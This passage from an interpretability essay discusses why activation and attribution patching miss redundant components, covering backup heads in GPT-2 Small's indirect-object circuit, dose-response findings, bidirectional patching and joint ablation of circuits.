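All of these methods use the effect of changing one component as the true measure of its influence. Suppose a metric is min(1, *a* + *b*), with *a* and *b* both at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching either alone leaves the metric at 1, but patching both lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero for both components, so attribution patching, like activation patching, shows no effect for either, while a taint tracker labels both.

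By the single-change standard, the two labels are false positives. If changing both components together also counts, the labels are correct and the two zeros are false negatives. Verification can't settle which standard to use, because it already applies the single-change one. The tests on ordinary programs also changed one byte at a time, so some of the labels that Ryan and colleagues counted as over-tainting may have marked bytes that matter only in combination.

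*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, both causes act at once, like two rocks that hit a bottle together. In preemption, the second cause acts only if the first one fails. Patching misses the first cause in both cases if the second fully compensates for its loss. If the second compensates only partly, patching may find the first cause but still miss the second.

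Mueller noted that researchers had not yet shown overdetermination in large language models. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each remains detectable. Edin and colleagues later found redundant tokens in attention, which are arguably an example of overdetermination, although they are inputs to a softmax rather than separate components. There is more evidence of preemption.

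### Backup heads

The best-known example is GPT-2 Small's circuit for the indirect object task, in which three attention heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

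To find such backups, their method measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already gone, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 60% |
| Attribution patching | 65% |
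| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 67% |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 94% |

A better gradient wouldn't close this gap. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based on these measurements can separate the two. A taint label can't either, because both heads have a path to the output. Gradients do work when the conditions change. Comparing AtP\* estimates from before and after removing the name movers also scored 94%.

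The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across 12 other test cases, the rank correlation between the growth in a head's effect and the head's measured role in the repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. On their account, these components already work against the main signal in the intact model, and removing the signal just takes away what they oppose. To test this, they varied the size of the change. Their dose λ is +1 when the main component has its clean activation, −1 when it has its activation from the contrast prompt, and 0 halfway between. They found that another component's contribution *E* follows a straight line:

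$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the clean run, +1 at the halfway point and +4 with the full patch. A researcher who compares only the clean and patched runs sees the contribution change from negative to positive and might conclude that a backup has switched on. If it had, its contribution would stay flat up to some dose and then rise.

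They tested four models on judging whether statements are true. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contribution at two other doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with a negative slope.

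*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found that the backup response grew as ten heads that retrieve information were removed from Pythia-410M one by one. Other heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped doing so.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a component whose line passes through zero at the clean activation would have no effect in the intact model and look dormant. In screening, patching can measure the negative effect of a component that opposes the answer in the clean run, provided the researcher keeps negative scores, but it will miss a component whose effect is near zero until something else changes. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words for true and false, so their proportions may not hold for components in general.

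### The direction and size of the change

Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the contrast run, finds some of what ordinary patching misses. Mueller recommends patching in both directions. The table shows the effect of patching a single component in each direction.

| Role of the component | Contrast value into the clean run | Clean value into the contrast run |
|---|---|---|
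| One of two, either of which is enough | answer unchanged | answer restored |
| One of two, both of which are needed | answer lost | answer not restored |
| Dormant backup | answer unchanged | answer not restored |

The first two rows are the OR and AND of two bits. Ordinary patching detects components that are necessary, and patching in the reverse direction detects those that are sufficient. Neither detects a backup that is dormant in the clean run, because copying its dormant activation into another run restores nothing.

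The contrast prompt determines the dose as well as the kind of information that changes. Some researchers set an activation to zero instead of using a contrast prompt, but the resulting dose varies. If a neuron is at 6 on the clean prompt and would be at 2 on the contrast prompt, zero overshoots the contrast value and gives a dose of −2. If it is at 2 on the clean prompt and would be at 6 on the contrast prompt, the dose is +2, so by this measure zeroing the neuron strengthens the clean signal instead of removing it.

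Averaging over prompts can also hide a component's influence. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that respond only to one name. Such a component can determine the answer on a prompt containing that name and still have a small average effect.

### Influence that stops before the output

Taint labels pass along every link in a chain, but influence measured by changing values sometimes doesn't. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. If the boulder is the source and survival is the sink, a taint tracker would label the sink, even though changing the source would not affect it.

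The label is a mistake if the goal is to explain the ducking, which requires the boulder, but not if the goal is only to predict the outcome. Mueller found a similar omission in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M. One part of the circuit promoted the next item in a list, but the circuit included nothing leading into that part, because earlier parts had too little effect on the final answer.

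Mueller used that part's activation as the sink instead of the model's answer. The search then found a chain of earlier parts that detect first single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Moving the sink closer recovers part of what a chain of taint labels would have shown, but someone has to choose the new sink.

### Patching components together

Patching several components at once is the direct remedy for redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, which make about 663,000 pairs and 254 million groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by adding one component at a time.

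Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination of heads by starting from a set already known to matter. They then need only two runs per remaining head for each prompt. This suits preemption, where ordinary patching may reveal the first cause, but with overdetermination there may be no known component to start from.

The subset-sampling runs could help here. In the min(1, a + b) example, a run that includes *a* lowers the metric only if it also includes *b*, which happens with probability *p*, so the estimate for *a* is −*p* instead of zero. Kramár and colleagues treat this as bias because they want the effect of patching *a* alone, but it is useful for finding redundant components. Larger subsets strengthen the effect but also add more interference from the other components in the subset.

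A large effect is also harder to interpret when it comes from changing several components at once. Li and Subramani also removed whole circuits from their five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP layers chosen by EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of these circuits shared the same MLP layers, which the models need for almost everything.

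Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their task but varied between examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and layers. A joint test can therefore confirm that a group of components matters without showing that it matters specifically for that task, so the test needs to be repeated on other tasks as a control.
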